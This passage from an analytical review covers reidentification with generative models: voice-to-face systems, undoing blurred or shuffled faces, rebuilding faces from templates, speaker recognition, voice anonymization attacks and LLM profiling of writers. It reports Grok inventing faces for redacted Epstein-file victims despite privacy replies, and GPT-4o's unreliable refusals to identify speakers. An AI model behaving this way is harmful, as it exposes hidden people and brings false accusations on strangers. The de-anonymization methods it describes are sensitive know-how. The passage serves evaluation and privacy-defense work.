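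The errors also suggest that the generated faces show the typical look of a group rather than a likeness, which would have to include whatever distinguishes the speaker from others in that group. High-pitched male voices, such as boys', sometimes produced faces with female features. One man got a different face when he spoke Chinese than when he said the same sentence in English. Oh and colleagues warn that hair color can appear in a portrait merely because many training speakers of a language share it.

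The group tested for this by searching a gallery of photographs for the speaker. The right face came first 10.92% of the time and was among the top ten 45.82% of the time. How good these results are depends on the size of the gallery, which the paper reports inconsistently. It describes a database of 5,000 images but gives the rate for random guessing as 1%, which would fit a gallery of 100. With 5,000 images, random guessing would put the right face first 0.02% of the time.

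The discrepancy greatly affects what the system's 10.92% success rate shows. With 100 faces, someone who knew only the speaker's sex and the one-in-seven age band could narrow the choice to about seven and would guess right 14% of the time, more often than the system did. With 5,000 faces, the same knowledge would leave about 357 and a success rate of 0.28%, so 10.92% would be strong evidence that the voice reveals much more than sex and age band.

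Oh and colleagues state that their method cannot recover a person's true identity because it draws only average-looking faces. That is a reasonable description of the pictures, but the gallery search compared the predicted numbers directly with the embeddings of the photographs, so a user could run it without generating a face.

Wen, Singh and Raj (2019), in *Face Reconstruction from Voice using Generative Adversarial Networks*, used 149,354 recordings and 139,572 photographs of 1,225 people. They trained their generator using feedback from two other networks, one that separated real faces from generated ones and one that identified the person in a picture. For speakers outside the training set, the generated face matched the speaker's sex 96.45% of the time.

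They then gave a matching program the generated face and two photographs, one of the speaker and one of an impostor. The program chose the speaker 76.07% of the time. If half the impostors were of the opposite sex, a program using only the speaker's sex would score about 75%, because it would get all of those pairs right and half of the others. When every impostor was of the same sex as the speaker, accuracy fell to 59.69%, against 50% for guessing, so the program was also using something other than sex, which could have been age or ancestry.

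A network that compared voices with faces directly, without generating a portrait, scored 70.91% on the same-sex test. Generating a portrait therefore seems to lose information. A specialist tool is better for someone who already has a gallery of suspects, while the portrait is mainly useful to people who want an image to look at or post.

The results were very different for people in the training set. Given new recordings of those 924 speakers, the system produced a face that a classifier matched to the right person 61.7% of the time, compared with about 0.1% for guessing. In effect, the system identified the speaker and then generated that person's face. A system trained on celebrity interviews would likely do the same for those celebrities.

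### Newer voice-to-face systems

Diffusion models have made the portraits sharper. In *See the Speaker*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found that an ordinary diffusion model drew markedly different faces from the same voice clip. They attribute this to the limited information in speech and the random noise the model starts from. To reduce the variation, they add the average of 10,000 faces to that noise, weighted to suit the voice. With this change and a training step that aligns voices with faces, the speaker's real face came first in 21.45% of searches, up from 12.82%.

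The generated face had the right sex 99.1% of the time and looked within ten years of the speaker's age 86.4% of the time. If that twenty-year range covers a quarter of the population, filtering by sex and age would cut a million candidates to about 125,000, and would exclude the speaker in roughly one case in seven.

The remedy also makes the portraits harder to interpret. Starting every attempt from an average face makes the portraits more alike, which hides variation that would show a user how little the voice reveals about the face. Some of the similarity may come from the shared starting point rather than the voice. Forty people who compared the system with earlier ones preferred its portraits for both image quality and resemblance to the speaker, but the best of six portraits can still be a poor likeness. In an illustration of the system, the group also added hair, clothing and backgrounds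 that had nothing to do with the audio.

Vox2Face (Ma, Wang and Sun, 2026) first converts a voice into the kind of embedding that ArcFace, a face recognition network, computes from photographs. A diffusion model then draws a face from that embedding. The speaker's real face was among the ten closest matches 32.1% of the time, compared with 29.8% for a strong earlier method. The similarity between the real and generated embeddings rose from 0.295 to 0.322, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. These gains are small, and the realism of a portrait does not show how much the voice revealed about the speaker's face.

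*Audio-based High-resolution Face Portrait Method* (Qin, Bu and Zhong, 2025) is by police researchers at the People's Public Security University of China. It reports improvements on two measures. One compares the overall statistics of generated and real images, and the other tracks how smoothly the picture changes as the generator's input changes. Neither measures whether a portrait shows the right person.

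Reported accuracy for the speaker's sex rose from about 95% to 99% between 2019 and 2025, but sex was already easy to infer from a voice. Wen and colleagues' same-sex test is still more informative than a gallery search among mixed faces. A stricter version would use impostors who also share the speaker's age, ancestry and language, so that only individual features could distinguish the speaker.

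People have also tried to predict faces from DNA. Identical twins look alike, so DNA contains far more information about a face than a voice does, but that information is hard to read. A prediction that gets sex, ancestry and eye color right still has to fill in most of the face's shape, and DNA does not record a scar, a haircut or weight gain. If police ran such a portrait through a face recognition system, the system would compare the whole face, including the invented parts, and return the closest match. Treating the portrait as a description of a group would at least keep an investigator from expecting it to identify one person.

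### Blurred, masked and scrambled faces

An image of a hidden face often contains much more usable information about the face than a voice recording does. A face reduced to a 16 by 16 mosaic still has 256 patches of color, and 20 bits are enough to single out one person in a million. Most of the information in those patches isn't about identity, because lighting and expression also affect the colors, but a mosaic can easily contain enough to identify someone, even if no human viewer could recognize them.

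In *Fantômas*, Todt, Hanisch and Strufe (2024) tested how well an attacker can undo 15 methods of anonymizing faces. They anonymized clear photographs of many people and trained a neural network to turn each altered picture back into the original. They then applied the network to altered pictures of 300 other people and had face recognition programs look for each person among clear photographs of all 300. Random guessing would be right about 0.3% of the time.

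Eleven of the 15 methods turned out to be at least partly reversible. The table gives some examples.

| Method | What it does to the face | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffling | Moves blocks or single pixels around in a fixed pattern | Almost fully reversible |
| "Snow" | Turns a share of the pixels gray | Almost fully reversible |
| Blur | Mixes each pixel with its neighbors | Partly reversible |
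| Averaging | Blends the face with the most similar faces of other people | At most 15% identified |
| Synthesis | Replaces the face with a newly generated one | At most 15% identified |

The network recovers a face in two ways, which Todt and colleagues call inversion and reconstruction. Inversion undoes the operation that hid the face. Shuffling pixels loses no information, so a network that works out where each pixel went can put them all back. Reconstruction fills gaps using knowledge of faces, for instance by inferring the color of one eye from the other. Recovering a blurred face mostly requires reconstruction, and the recovered pictures never did as well as clear ones.

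Averaging and synthesis resist both because they overwrite the face with other people's features or invented ones. Even so, identifying 15% of 300 people is about 45 times the rate for guessing, and another attack might do better. For three of the four averaging and synthesis methods, a face recognition system did better when it skipped the repair step and compared the hidden face with altered reference pictures. A generated portrait can therefore be worse evidence than the hidden face it came from. The group's explanation is that a wrongly reconstructed feature misleads face recognition more than a missing one does.

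The "snow" method came with a valid guarantee of differential privacy, but the guarantee covered only single pixels, so the network could still recover the person. A publisher who relies on such a proof should check its definition of a record.

Two of the 15 methods are reversible by design. One moves every pixel to a new place according to a secret key, and the other covers the face with semi-transparent images chosen with a key. The owner can restore the original later, which is useful for security footage that a court may need. But the whole face is still in the file, and only the key protects it. The pixel-moving method used the same pattern for every picture, so an attacker who had some before-and-after pairs could learn the pattern by matching colors and recover the pictures almost completely without the key. Blur has no key to steal and permanently removes some detail, but it leaves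 enough that a trained network can often identify the person.

Todt and colleagues deliberately tested the anonymization methods under conditions that favored the attacker. The pictures were large, well-lit celebrity portraits, the person was always among the 300 candidates, and the attacker could apply the same anonymization to other photographs. Training on a different strength of blur lowered the attacker's success rate, and training on a different method lowered it further. A blurred face in the background of a newspaper photograph would be much harder to identify.

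A general image editor hasn't had this training, so asking one to sharpen a face is a much weaker attack. But anyone who can download the editor's weights can blur public photographs and fine-tune it on the pairs. Real faces may not be necessary, since for most methods the attack also worked on real photographs after training on computer-generated people. The study used a simple network, and its authors expect that a more advanced one could do better.

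Generators can also protect people. Todt and colleagues had 450 people rate the altered pictures, and only one method, a synthesis method, both looked more natural than average and was hard to reverse. A newspaper that wants to shield a witness may therefore do better with a generated face than with a blur, provided it labels the picture, since an unlabeled one could get a lookalike into trouble.

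Makeup filters and cartoon avatars are milder ways of hiding a face. *AIFR* (2026) describes a method for recovering a person's face embedding from a portrait altered in either way and comparing it with stored ones. Its cartoon test uses 900 anime-style pictures of 50 people. The cartoons used to develop the method were made by InstantID, a generator designed to preserve a person's identity when the style changes. Success on such pictures would matter to people who use generated avatars as a disguise, but it would not show that the method can identify the person behind a hand-drawn character.

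### Faces rebuilt from stored templates

A face template is the embedding that a face recognition system stores in place of a photograph. The system uses the template to tell people apart, so what it discards is mostly things like lighting and pose. Of the inputs in this section, a template is likely to contain the most information about identity. Companies may still present storing templates as a privacy measure, because a list of numbers isn't recognizable as a face.

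Turning it back into a picture takes three steps:

1. Collect many photographs of faces and compute the template of each one with the face recognition network.
2. Train a generator to draw each photograph when given its template.
3. Give the generator a template whose photograph is missing.

The training photographs don't need to include the person whose face is being generated, because the generator learns how the numbers correspond to faces in general. Speech2Face's decoder already worked this way in 2019. *StyleYourSmile* (2025) mentions several later examples, including Arc2Face, a diffusion model that generates faces from templates alone. The paper also notes that researchers have inverted face recognition networks with only black-box access. Keeping a network's parameters secret therefore doesn't guarantee safety.

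The generator still makes up what the template leaves out, such as the hair and the background. This is much less of an obstacle than it is with a voice, because the template keeps the features a user needs to recognize the person or search for them in another database.

A leaked template is worse than a leaked password because the person can't replace their face. Someone could use the rebuilt picture to search the web for the person or try to pass a face check. Todt and colleagues point out that an international standard, ISO 24745, requires methods for protecting templates to be irreversible. A protected template is a transformed version that should allow comparison without revealing the original numbers, but ordinary embeddings stored by a developer lack this protection.

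Image generators that keep a person's face the same from picture to picture often take a face embedding as a condition, so a reviewer can immediately list generating a face from a stored template as a possible use. If the embedding comes from a face recognition network that other organizations also use, someone who steals a template from one of them may be able to feed it in unchanged. If it comes from the developer's private network, the thief must first learn to translate the stolen template into that network's embeddings.

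It is easy to misjudge how well a rebuilt face preserves a person's identity. *AIFR* measures this by running its rebuilt faces back through a face recognition network. If that network also supplied the templates used to train the generator, the generator may have learned to reproduce the network's quirks. The score would then exaggerate the resemblance that a person or a different system would find. Similarly, a talking-face generator can learn to score well on the lip-reading model used to evaluate it.

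Suppose a reviewer rebuilds the faces of 1,000 volunteers from their stored templates. The original system matches 950 of them to the photographs used to make the templates, which indicates the risk that someone could fool that system. A different system matches 600 of them to other photographs of the same people, which is a better estimate of how many people a thief could find elsewhere. A reviewer should report both figures, along with how often each system accepts two different people as the same person.

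### Black boxes and invented faces

Users of X have asked Grok to remove masks, which usually leave the eyes and forehead visible, and black boxes that cover the whole face. In the Minneapolis case in January 2026, people harassed two uninvolved men because of a name that spread with the face Grok invented for a masked immigration agent.

Later that month, the US Justice Department released 3.5 million pages of documents about the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, with black boxes over many faces. Users asked Grok to "unblur" children and women in the photographs. The investigative group Bellingcat reviewed 31 such requests from January 30 to February 5 and found that Grok had generated an image for 27 of them, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1511* (2026). Grok produced images even though some of its replies mentioned privacy protections.

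That is 87% of the requests Bellingcat found. They weren't a random sample, so the figure isn't Grok's overall rate of compliance, but it is enough to show that the safeguards were unreliable. After Bellingcat contacted X, later requests appeared to be blocked, which suggests that the company could have blocked many of the earlier ones.

Futurism's *Grok Grotesqueries* repeats Bellingcat's verdict that some of the pictures were "believable" and others "comically bad". The believable ones are more dangerous because nothing in them shows that the face is invented. DW reports that one post asking Grok to unblur a girl's face had more than 17.6 million views, and explains that the generated faces are made up and create false leads. Giancarlo Fiorella, Bellingcat's research director, told a Canadian news channel how people were using Grok this way, and CP24's *ai and the epstein files* (2026)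 reports that fake images were spreading as a result.

The law that required the release also required the department to hide information that could identify victims. A fabricated face doesn't directly undo that protection, but it encourages strangers to keep looking for the victim, and anyone who resembles the picture may be accused of being the person in it. DW adds that real information can sometimes survive behind a redaction, so it is safe to assume the face is invented when the redaction is a solid black box, but not when it is a blur.

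Ordinary face recognition did much better on the faces that nobody had covered. *We identified more than 400 people in photos from the Epstein files* (Lee, 2026) presents a searchable website, built with face recognition, that shows who appears in pictures with whom. It reports that 170 of the people it names had not been publicly identified in the photographs before. A generator would only have added errors, since the faces were visible and the task was to match them to other photographs and check the names. For uncovered faces, the risk therefore comes from specialist face recognition rather than from generators.

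### Measuring likeness and false accusations

A generator that produces the right face exposes someone who had reason to stay hidden, such as a witness, while a convincing but wrong face harms a stranger and sometimes the hidden person as well. Reviewers need to measure these harms separately, because lowering a generator's accuracy can shift harm from hidden people to strangers, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show.

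The test described earlier for image editors compares each generated face with the volunteer and with similar people. Two more controls would show where a match comes from. One is a portrait the generator makes from a written description of the volunteer's sex, age, ancestry and hair. The other, for hidden faces, is a portrait it makes from the same photograph with a solid box over the whole face.

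Suppose a face recognition program has to pick each volunteer from 100 people of similar appearance, so guessing would succeed 1% of the time. It succeeds with 30% of the portraits generated from blurred photographs, 2% of those generated from written descriptions and 1% of those generated from photographs with the face boxed out. The generator is clearly recovering identifying information from the blurred photographs. If portraits generated from the volunteers' voices also scored 2%, the voice would have added nothing beyond the description. A high score for the boxed photographs would suggest that the program was using hair or clothing at the edge of the box, or that the generator had already learned the person's face in training.

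The reviewer should generate several portraits from each input and record all of them, not just the best. The reviewer should test volunteers who are absent from the training data and, separately, well-known people who are likely to be in it, because Wen and colleagues' results differed so much between the two groups. For blurred faces, the reviewer should test an open-weight model again after fine-tuning it on pairs of clear and blurred photographs.

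To measure the risk to strangers, the reviewer can search for the same portraits in a gallery that contains none of the volunteers, so that every match is false. If 40 of 200 portraits produce a match the face recognition system would normally accept, one portrait in five could cast suspicion on an uninvolved person. The rate depends on the size of the gallery, so the reviewer should use a gallery as large as those in real searches, or report its size with the result.

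That test covers people whom software might pick out, but the men in Missouri and elsewhere were targeted because of a name. The reviewer should therefore also record how often the product agrees to reveal a face, whether it offers a name, and whether it marks the picture as invented with a label that remains when someone saves and reposts it. To measure how convincing the wrong faces are, the reviewer could show the portraits to people who don't know their origin and ask whether each one is a real photograph of the hidden person. An image editor that complies with 27 of 31 requests and fools most viewers has a serious problem even if it never gets a face right.

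## Identifying and profiling speakers with voice models

A recording of a voice can be enough to recognize that voice when it turns up again, though it reveals little about the speaker's face. To read a new sentence in someone's voice, a voice cloner has to extract what makes the voice distinctive from a sample recording and ignore the words in the sample. Speaker recognition requires the same step.

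The result is usually a speaker embedding. Two recordings of the same person should have embeddings that are closer together than those of recordings of different people. Software often measures closeness by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point in the same direction. Someone who has the network that computes the embeddings can therefore check whether two recordings come from the same speaker, which researchers call speaker verification.

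### How voice cloners represent a speaker

Early voice cloners used embeddings from speaker recognition networks. In *Transfer Learning from Speaker Verification to Multispeaker Text-To-Speech Synthesis*, Jia, Zhang and colleagues (2018) trained a verification network at Google on noisy recordings of thousands of people. They fed its embeddings to a separate text-to-speech network, which could imitate a new speaker from a few seconds of speech. In *Zero-Shot Multi-Speaker Text-To-Speech*, Cooper, Lai and colleagues (2019) found that a type of embedding that worked better for verifying speakers also made cloned voices sound more natural and more like the speaker. So developers had a reason to build good recognition networks into their cloners.

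Later cloners could work without a borrowed network. *Better speech synthesis through scaling* (2023) describes TorToiSe, whose encoders were trained alongside the generator and average their results over several clips. Many current systems also turn speech into tokens, which are codes from a fixed list. *AuEmoChat* (2026) describes a codec, a program that compresses and restores sound, that uses separate codes for the words, the intonation, the tone of the voice and the remaining detail. Other cloners, such as Clark and colleagues' model with its 192 numbers, still use a separate speaker encoder.

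Recognition networks also score the finished clones, because human listeners are expensive. *Rethinking Automated Voice Similarity by Shifting from EER to Embedding Geometry* (2026) found that some networks' scores matched human judgments of similarity more than three times as well as others', though the closer-matching networks were no better at verifying speakers. A high similarity score therefore doesn't guarantee that people will think the clone sounds like the original speaker.

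### Equal error rate

Suppose a verification system compares 200 pairs of recordings by the same person and 1,000 pairs by different people, and accepts every pair with a similarity above 0.5. It wrongly rejects 4 of the 200 matching pairs, or 2%, and wrongly accepts 90 of the 1,000 non-matching pairs, or 9%. With a threshold of 0.6, it rejects 10 matching pairs and accepts 50 non-matching pairs. Both error rates are now 5%, so the system has an equal error rate (EER) of 5%, compared with 50% for random guessing.

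A system with a low equal error rate (EER) may still be unable to pick one voice out of a large population. At the threshold where false matches and missed matches both occur 1% of the time, a search through 100,000 people would wrongly accept about 1,000 of them. A stricter threshold would produce fewer false matches but miss the right person more often.

A cloned voice can also produce a match. *Vulnerabilities of Audio-Based Biometric Authentication Systems Against Deepfake Speech Synthesis* (2026) tested a leading verification system that accepted only 0.01% of human impostors, and found that cloned voices often got past it. Anyone who treats a voice match as proof could accuse the person whose voice was cloned.

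### Speaker identity inside speech generators

Jia and colleagues put a recognition network into a generator, whereas Cho, Żelasko and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Speaker Embedding from Text-to-Speech*, used speech generation to train a recognition network. They trained a speaker encoder together with a text-to-speech model, without speaker labels. The text-to-speech model already had the words, so the encoder was most useful when it supplied what the text left out, including the voice. They then discarded the text-to-speech model and used the encoder to compare speakers.

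In *Text-Independent Speaker Verification Using Discrete Audio Tokens*, Liang, Li and Lee (2026) trained recognition networks on tokens from EnCodec, the kind of codec that many speech generators build on.

| What the system learned from | Audiobooks, EER | Celebrity interviews, EER |
|---|---|---|
| Speech generation alone (Cho and colleagues) | 1.12–1.49% | 6.37–9.78% |
| Speaker labels, same network design (Cho and colleagues) | 1.32% | 4.84% |
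| EnCodec tokens and speaker labels (Liang and colleagues) | – | 3.38% |
| The same, imitating an ordinary recognition network (Liang and colleagues) | – | 2.25% |
| Ordinary sound features and speaker labels (Liang and colleagues) | – | 2.21% |

In Cho and colleagues' experiments, learning to generate speech worked about as well as learning from speaker labels on clean audiobooks, but clearly worse on noisier interviews. All their systems used the same final scoring step, which normally requires speaker labels, so the results don't show what someone could do with unlabeled recordings alone.

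One of their generators learned from transcripts with a word error rate of 44%. Most of its speech was nonsense, yet its encoder had an EER of 1.36% on audiobooks, almost the same as the 1.34% with human transcripts. A reviewer therefore can't judge from a generator's speech how well its encoder recognizes people.

Liang and colleagues found that EnCodec's tokens keep most of the information about who is speaking. But the codec didn't recognize anybody by itself. To use that information, the group had to train a network on labeled recordings of 1,211 people. Heavier compression removed much of the information. In a larger experiment, the equal error rate rose from 1.05% at 24 kilobits per second to 9.24% at 1.5.

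*Extracting Voice Styles from Frozen TTS Models via Gradient-Based Inverse Optimization* (2026) is closer to inverse use in the strict sense, because it recovers a generator's condition from a recording. The study found voice settings that made an unmodified text-to-speech model imitate real speakers. A verification system that let through 5% of impostors accepted 89.1% of these imitations as the target speaker, compared with 2.7% of the preset voices they started from. The settings can therefore describe individual voices in some detail. Identifying speakers this way would also require two recordings of one person to yield similar settings, which this result does not establish.

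Speech generators can also score candidate labels. *VoiceLens* (2023) describes a model that generates new speaker embeddings and can compute the exact likelihood of an embedding under a given label. Another network must first turn the recording into an embedding. Bayes' rule then turns the embedding's likelihoods under different labels into a guess at the speaker's characteristics.

### Sex, age, accent and health

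Speech generators have to represent age, accent and mood as well as identity, because a voice needs all of these to be convincing. *Robust Speech Emotion Recognition under Tone-Word Conflict* (2026) recognizes emotions using tokens designed for speech generation, because these tokens capture fine details of intonation.

*Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026) trained separate classifiers, so its results show what recordings reveal rather than what a generator can infer. With several recordings per speaker, the classifiers got the sex right 99% of the time, compared with 55% for random guesses weighted by how common each answer was. They scored 73–75% for accent, compared with 39% for guessing, and 57–60% for profession, compared with 42%. Their 83–85% for age was only 12–14 points better than guessing, which would have scored 71%. The predicted attributes formed a unique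 combination for 31.9% of speakers, and the true attributes did for 38.9%. However, a unique combination can still be wrong, in which case it would point to the wrong person or to nobody.

Generative models that accept sound can answer questions about a speaker directly. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 of them on 22,064 real recordings, taken mainly from public lectures. The nine open models averaged 92.9% on sex. The best scores on other attributes were 50.3% for age, 54.1% for accent, 49.6% for health and 61.2% for income. Models that received only a transcript did worse than random guessing, which suggests that the useful clues were in the sound, though they could have come from the room or the microphone rather than the voice.

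The results for health and income are doubtful. Eight of the nine open models scored between 45% and 50% on health, although they differed widely on other attributes. Their health scores could be this close if they mostly gave the same stock answer. The model that scored best on income got only 8.0% on social class and 20.8% on age, so its income score may be due more to a tendency to favor certain answers than to anything in the voice.

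*VoxSafeBench* (2026) used easier questions, with three age groups and a choice between native and non-native accents. Gemini 3 Pro scored 76% on age and 90% on accent, ahead of GPT-4o's 58.5% and 80.5%. People scored 95% and 98.5%.

### The 2025 study of GPT-4o, Gemini and Qwen

Older voice assistants transcribed speech and passed only the text to a language model. End-to-end audio models process the sound itself, so they also receive information about who is speaking and how. *The Model Hears You* (He, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tested what three of these models could infer from that information.

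To test speaker identification, the group collected clips of 12 public figures from videos published after GPT-4o's training data ended, then removed those whose speaker a model could identify from the words alone. To test emotion recognition, they used 174 clips of actors reading neutral sentences in a happy or angry voice. The table gives each model's accuracy on the clips it answered.

| Task | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen2-Audio |
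|---|---|---|---|
| Naming the speaker, average of the 12 people | 51% | 24% | 4% |
| Naming the speaker, lowest and highest | 11.5–100% | 4.1–54.4% | 0–23.1% |
| Happy clips | 84.6% | 93.1% | 55.2% |
| Angry clips | 48.3% | 27.6% | 96.6% |
| All emotion clips | 62.6% | 60.3% | 75.9% |

GPT-4o's average of 51% is high for a task with no list of names to choose from. The 100% figure is for Donald Trump, but only 31 of his clips passed the filter, and GPT-4o answered about 26 of them. The filter also may not have removed every clue from the words. A clip about mathematics might not identify a speaker by itself but could help a model choose between two similar voices.

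He and colleagues write that the ability extends to private individuals, but they tested only public figures. Private individuals would probably be much harder to name, since Wen and colleagues' voice-to-face system did far better on people from its training set.

The emotion results are weak. With two possible answers, guessing would score about 50%. Gemini scored 93.1% on happy clips but 27.6% on angry ones, so it probably tended to answer "happy", while Qwen tended to answer "angry".

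An earlier version of the paper, *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models* by He, Qi and colleagues (2025), tests whether GPT-4o can identify a speaker's sex. GPT-4o scored 93.2% and 90.7% in two tests with 43 computer-generated voices that all read the same text. Real voices may be harder to classify, since a company that sells a "female" voice has little reason to make it ambiguous. GPT-4o's accuracy on ethnicity ranged from 91.3% for Black speakers to zero for three of the seven groups, with only ten clips per group.

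A voice can also affect an answer that shouldn't depend on it. When computer-generated voices each claimed to be a great construction worker, GPT-4o recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%). Some other scenarios showed little or no difference.

OpenAI tested GPT-4o for speaker identification before release and trained it to refuse requests to identify speakers, but trained refusals were not reliable in this study.

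### Voice anonymization and its attackers

Speech generators can also hide who is speaking. Voice anonymization replaces the speaker's voice with another while keeping the words and, in many systems, the emotion. Panariello, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Preemptive defense against re-identification attacks on voice anonymization via adversarial perturbation*, describe a system that works as follows:

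1. A network turns the recording into tokens that mainly represent what the person said.
2. A codec turns a sample of a different voice into tokens that represent how it sounds.
3. A generator combines the two into tokens for the same words in the new voice.
4. The codec's decoder turns these tokens into speech.

The speaker can still be identified if the tokens from the first step keep traces of the original voice. Word choice can also identify someone, and changing the voice doesn't affect it.

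Researchers test anonymization by having an attacker compare the disguised recording with known recordings of possible speakers. A higher equal error rate (EER) means better protection, and 50% is ideal. In *The VoicePrivacy 2024 Challenge Evaluation Plan* (2024), the codec-based system raised the EER for men in one set of recordings from 0.93% to 31.06%.

These figures depend heavily on which recordings the attacker uses for comparison. In *Introducing the VoicePrivacy Initiative* (2020), the EER was 47–58% when the attacker used ordinary recordings, but fell to 26–37% when those recordings had gone through the same anonymizer as the target speech.

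*The First VoicePrivacy Attacker Challenge* (Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues, 2025) invited teams to attack seven anonymization systems. The best attacks lowered the equal error rate (EER) by 7 to 18 percentage points, a relative drop of 25–44%. The most successful attack on six of the seven systems adapted an existing speaker recognition network to anonymized speech. The best anonymizers still had EERs above 25%. According to *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge* (2026), systems that had been rated at least 40% dropped to the 20% category, and their ranking changed.

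The 2026 challenge made the attacker stronger again. *The VoicePrivacy 2026 challenge evaluation plan* (2026) describes the attacker as a network trained on large amounts of converted speech, and extends the tests to French, Spanish and German. Panariello and colleagues found that the codec-based system's EER fell from 30.3% to 14.3% against this attacker, and another system's fell from 34.3% to 21.3%.

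Suppose ten people are equally likely to have made an anonymous recording, and the attacker's system accepts one of them as a match. The probability that this person made it rises from 10% to about 20% if the system's EER is 30.3%, and to about 40% if the EER is 14.3%. A 40% probability is far from proof, but it could be enough for an employer looking for a whistleblower to act on.

Panariello and colleagues propose protecting the known recordings too. Before someone posts a recording, software adds faint noise that makes the anonymizer garble it, so an attacker can't prepare a clean sample for comparison. This raised the codec-based system's EER from 14.3% to 45.1%, but a speech recognizer's word error rate on the protected recordings rose from 1.9% to 29.6%. Milder noise gave an EER of 44.5% with a word error rate of 7.0%. The method doesn't protect recordings an attacker already has.

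An average can also hide people at high risk. *A Large-Scale Per-Speaker Analysis of Re-identification Risk in Speech Anonymization* (2026) found that few speakers were consistently easy or hard to identify, because the risk to each person depended strongly on the anonymizer and the attack. A developer therefore can't simply warn a fixed group of people with distinctive voices. *Evaluating voice anonymisation using similarity rank disclosure* (2026) used a measure that does not depend on a threshold and found leaks that the EER did not detect.

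### Synthetic speech for training speech recognizers

A text-to-speech model can also generate training data for a speech recognizer, because the transcript of each recording is known in advance. This is most useful for speech that is hard to collect. *Low-Burden Data Augmentation for Dysarthric ASR via Zero-Shot Voice Cloning* (2026) clones the voices of people with dysarthria, a condition that impairs speech, using a single recording of each person. The clones matched some speakers closely but varied widely for others, so the benefit may be uneven.

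In Liu and colleagues' lip-reading tests, video animated from computer-generated speech lowered the word error rate about two-thirds as much as video animated from real recordings did.

### Testing a voice generator

A reviewer should test each part of a voice generator separately, because users may be able to download an encoder or a codec on its own. The volunteer test described earlier works for an encoder. For a codec, a reviewer can follow *Beyond Fixed Frames* (2026) by leaving the codec unchanged, training a small network on its tokens, and measuring how often that network gets the speaker or the emotion wrong. The reviewer should train the same small network on ordinary sound features for comparison. Clips from one recording session should not appear in both training and testing, or the network may learn to recognize the microphone.

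The review should also say which part of a system did the recognizing. Cho and colleagues' encoder learned to distinguish voices through speech generation, and the audio models in the 2025 study answered the questions themselves, so both results come from the generators. The attribute classifiers and the VoicePrivacy attackers are separate recognition networks, which people could still use if a new voice generator were withheld. Liang and colleagues' system falls in between because it needs both the codec's tokens and a recognition network that someone has to train.

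If the model can answer questions about recordings, the reviewer should ask it about speakers' age, sex, accent, emotion and health, and report the results for each group of speakers. Asking the same questions about a transcript and an empty recording shows how much the model relies on the words or on default guesses. The reviewer should also count refusals separately from wrong answers. Wang and colleagues' test counts refusals as wrong, so GPT-4o's score of 4.3% on sex is almost no evidence of what the model can detect from a voice.

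Tests of speaker identification should include both well-known and private volunteers, some of whom are not on the list of candidates. A system that matches an unlisted speaker to someone on the list would be dangerous to the people listed, even if it usually identified them correctly from their own voices.

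## Profiling and de-anonymizing writers with text models

In the HearSay tests of audio models, a transcript alone revealed almost nothing about the speaker. Online comments can reveal far more, because people often write about their own jobs, commutes and families in them. A language model can use such comments to profile the writer, and sometimes to name them. Nobody has to convert the model for this, because it already answers questions in words.

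### Why predicting text involves guessing about the writer

A language model learns by predicting the next word in an enormous amount of text. What comes next depends partly on who is writing, so clues about the writer improve the predictions. If w stands for a type of writer, then

p(next word | text) = sum over all w of p(next word | text, w) × p(w | text)

The last term is the probability of each type of writer given the text so far, which is attribute inference.

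Suppose 20% of writers are British and the rest are American. After "I stopped to fill the car with", the British write "petrol" 90% of the time and the Americans 1%. A model that ignored the writer's nationality would give "petrol" a probability of about 19%. If the writer has already used the spelling "colour", as 95% of the British and 1% of the Americans do, the chance that the writer is British rises to 96%, and the probability of "petrol" rises to 86%. Training rewards this adjustment even when nobody asks the model where the writer lives, and a chat model's user can ask it that question directly.

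Some language models keep a running numerical summary of what they have read. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) offers evidence that this summary contains personal information about the writer. A separate program estimated the ages of 300 invented authors from the summaries alone. Its estimates were off by 6.56 years on average, compared with 11.30 years for always guessing the median. Language models had written the authors' comments, so the clues may have been more stereotyped than those in real comments.

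### Attribute inference since 2023

*Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) was the first large study to measure how well language models infer personal attributes from a person's writing. The researchers gave nine models the comments from 520 real Reddit profiles and asked for eight attributes of each writer. In one of their examples, a commuter complains about waiting for a "hook turn", and GPT-4 infers that the writer lives in Melbourne, where drivers use that maneuver.

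GPT-4's first guess was right 85.5% of the time, and one of its first three guesses was right 95.2% of the time. Its accuracy ranged from 97.8% for sex to 62.5% for income. It reached 86.2% for location even though it had to name the place itself rather than choose from a list. Larger models did better, with the smallest version of Meta's Llama 2 scoring 51% and the largest 66%.

The answers counted as correct were human guesses. Members of the group read each profile and could see the forum names and use search engines for difficult cases. The test included only answers they were at least quite certain about. The 85.5% therefore measures how often GPT-4 agreed with careful readers who had more information, not how often it was right about the person.

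GPT-4 could still often infer personal attributes after obvious clues were removed. When a commercial tool deleted places, ages, dates and similar details, the model's accuracy on location fell from about 86% to 55%. Across all types of attribute, accuracy fell from 85.0% to 43.9% for the easiest to infer and from 69.2% to 61.5% for the hardest. The figures for the hardest are consistent with nine and eight correct answers out of 13, a difference of only one.

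Newer models are hard to compare on the same test because Staab and colleagues kept the profiles private. *SPARC* (2026) describes a public substitute, SynthPAI, with more than 7,800 comments that language models wrote while playing invented people. Some later studies also use old models. *GraphProfiler* (2026), for example, ran its profiling experiments on GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

Newer results vary with the kind of detail being inferred. In *Evaluating Personal Information Output from Conversational Interactions in Generative AI Systems* (2026), 90% of GPT-5.2's inferences about the languages people used got high scores, compared with 67% for where they lived and 45% for their families. These percentages are consistent with samples of about ten, so they are rough. *Subject-level Inference for Realistic Text Anonymization Evaluation* (2026) also found that accuracy fell as details became harder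 to infer.

### From a profile to a name

A profile identifies someone only after somebody matches it to a person. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) automated that step in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*. They note that with AutoProfiler, a 2025 system that inferred attributes with 85–92% accuracy, people still did the matching by searching LinkedIn by hand.

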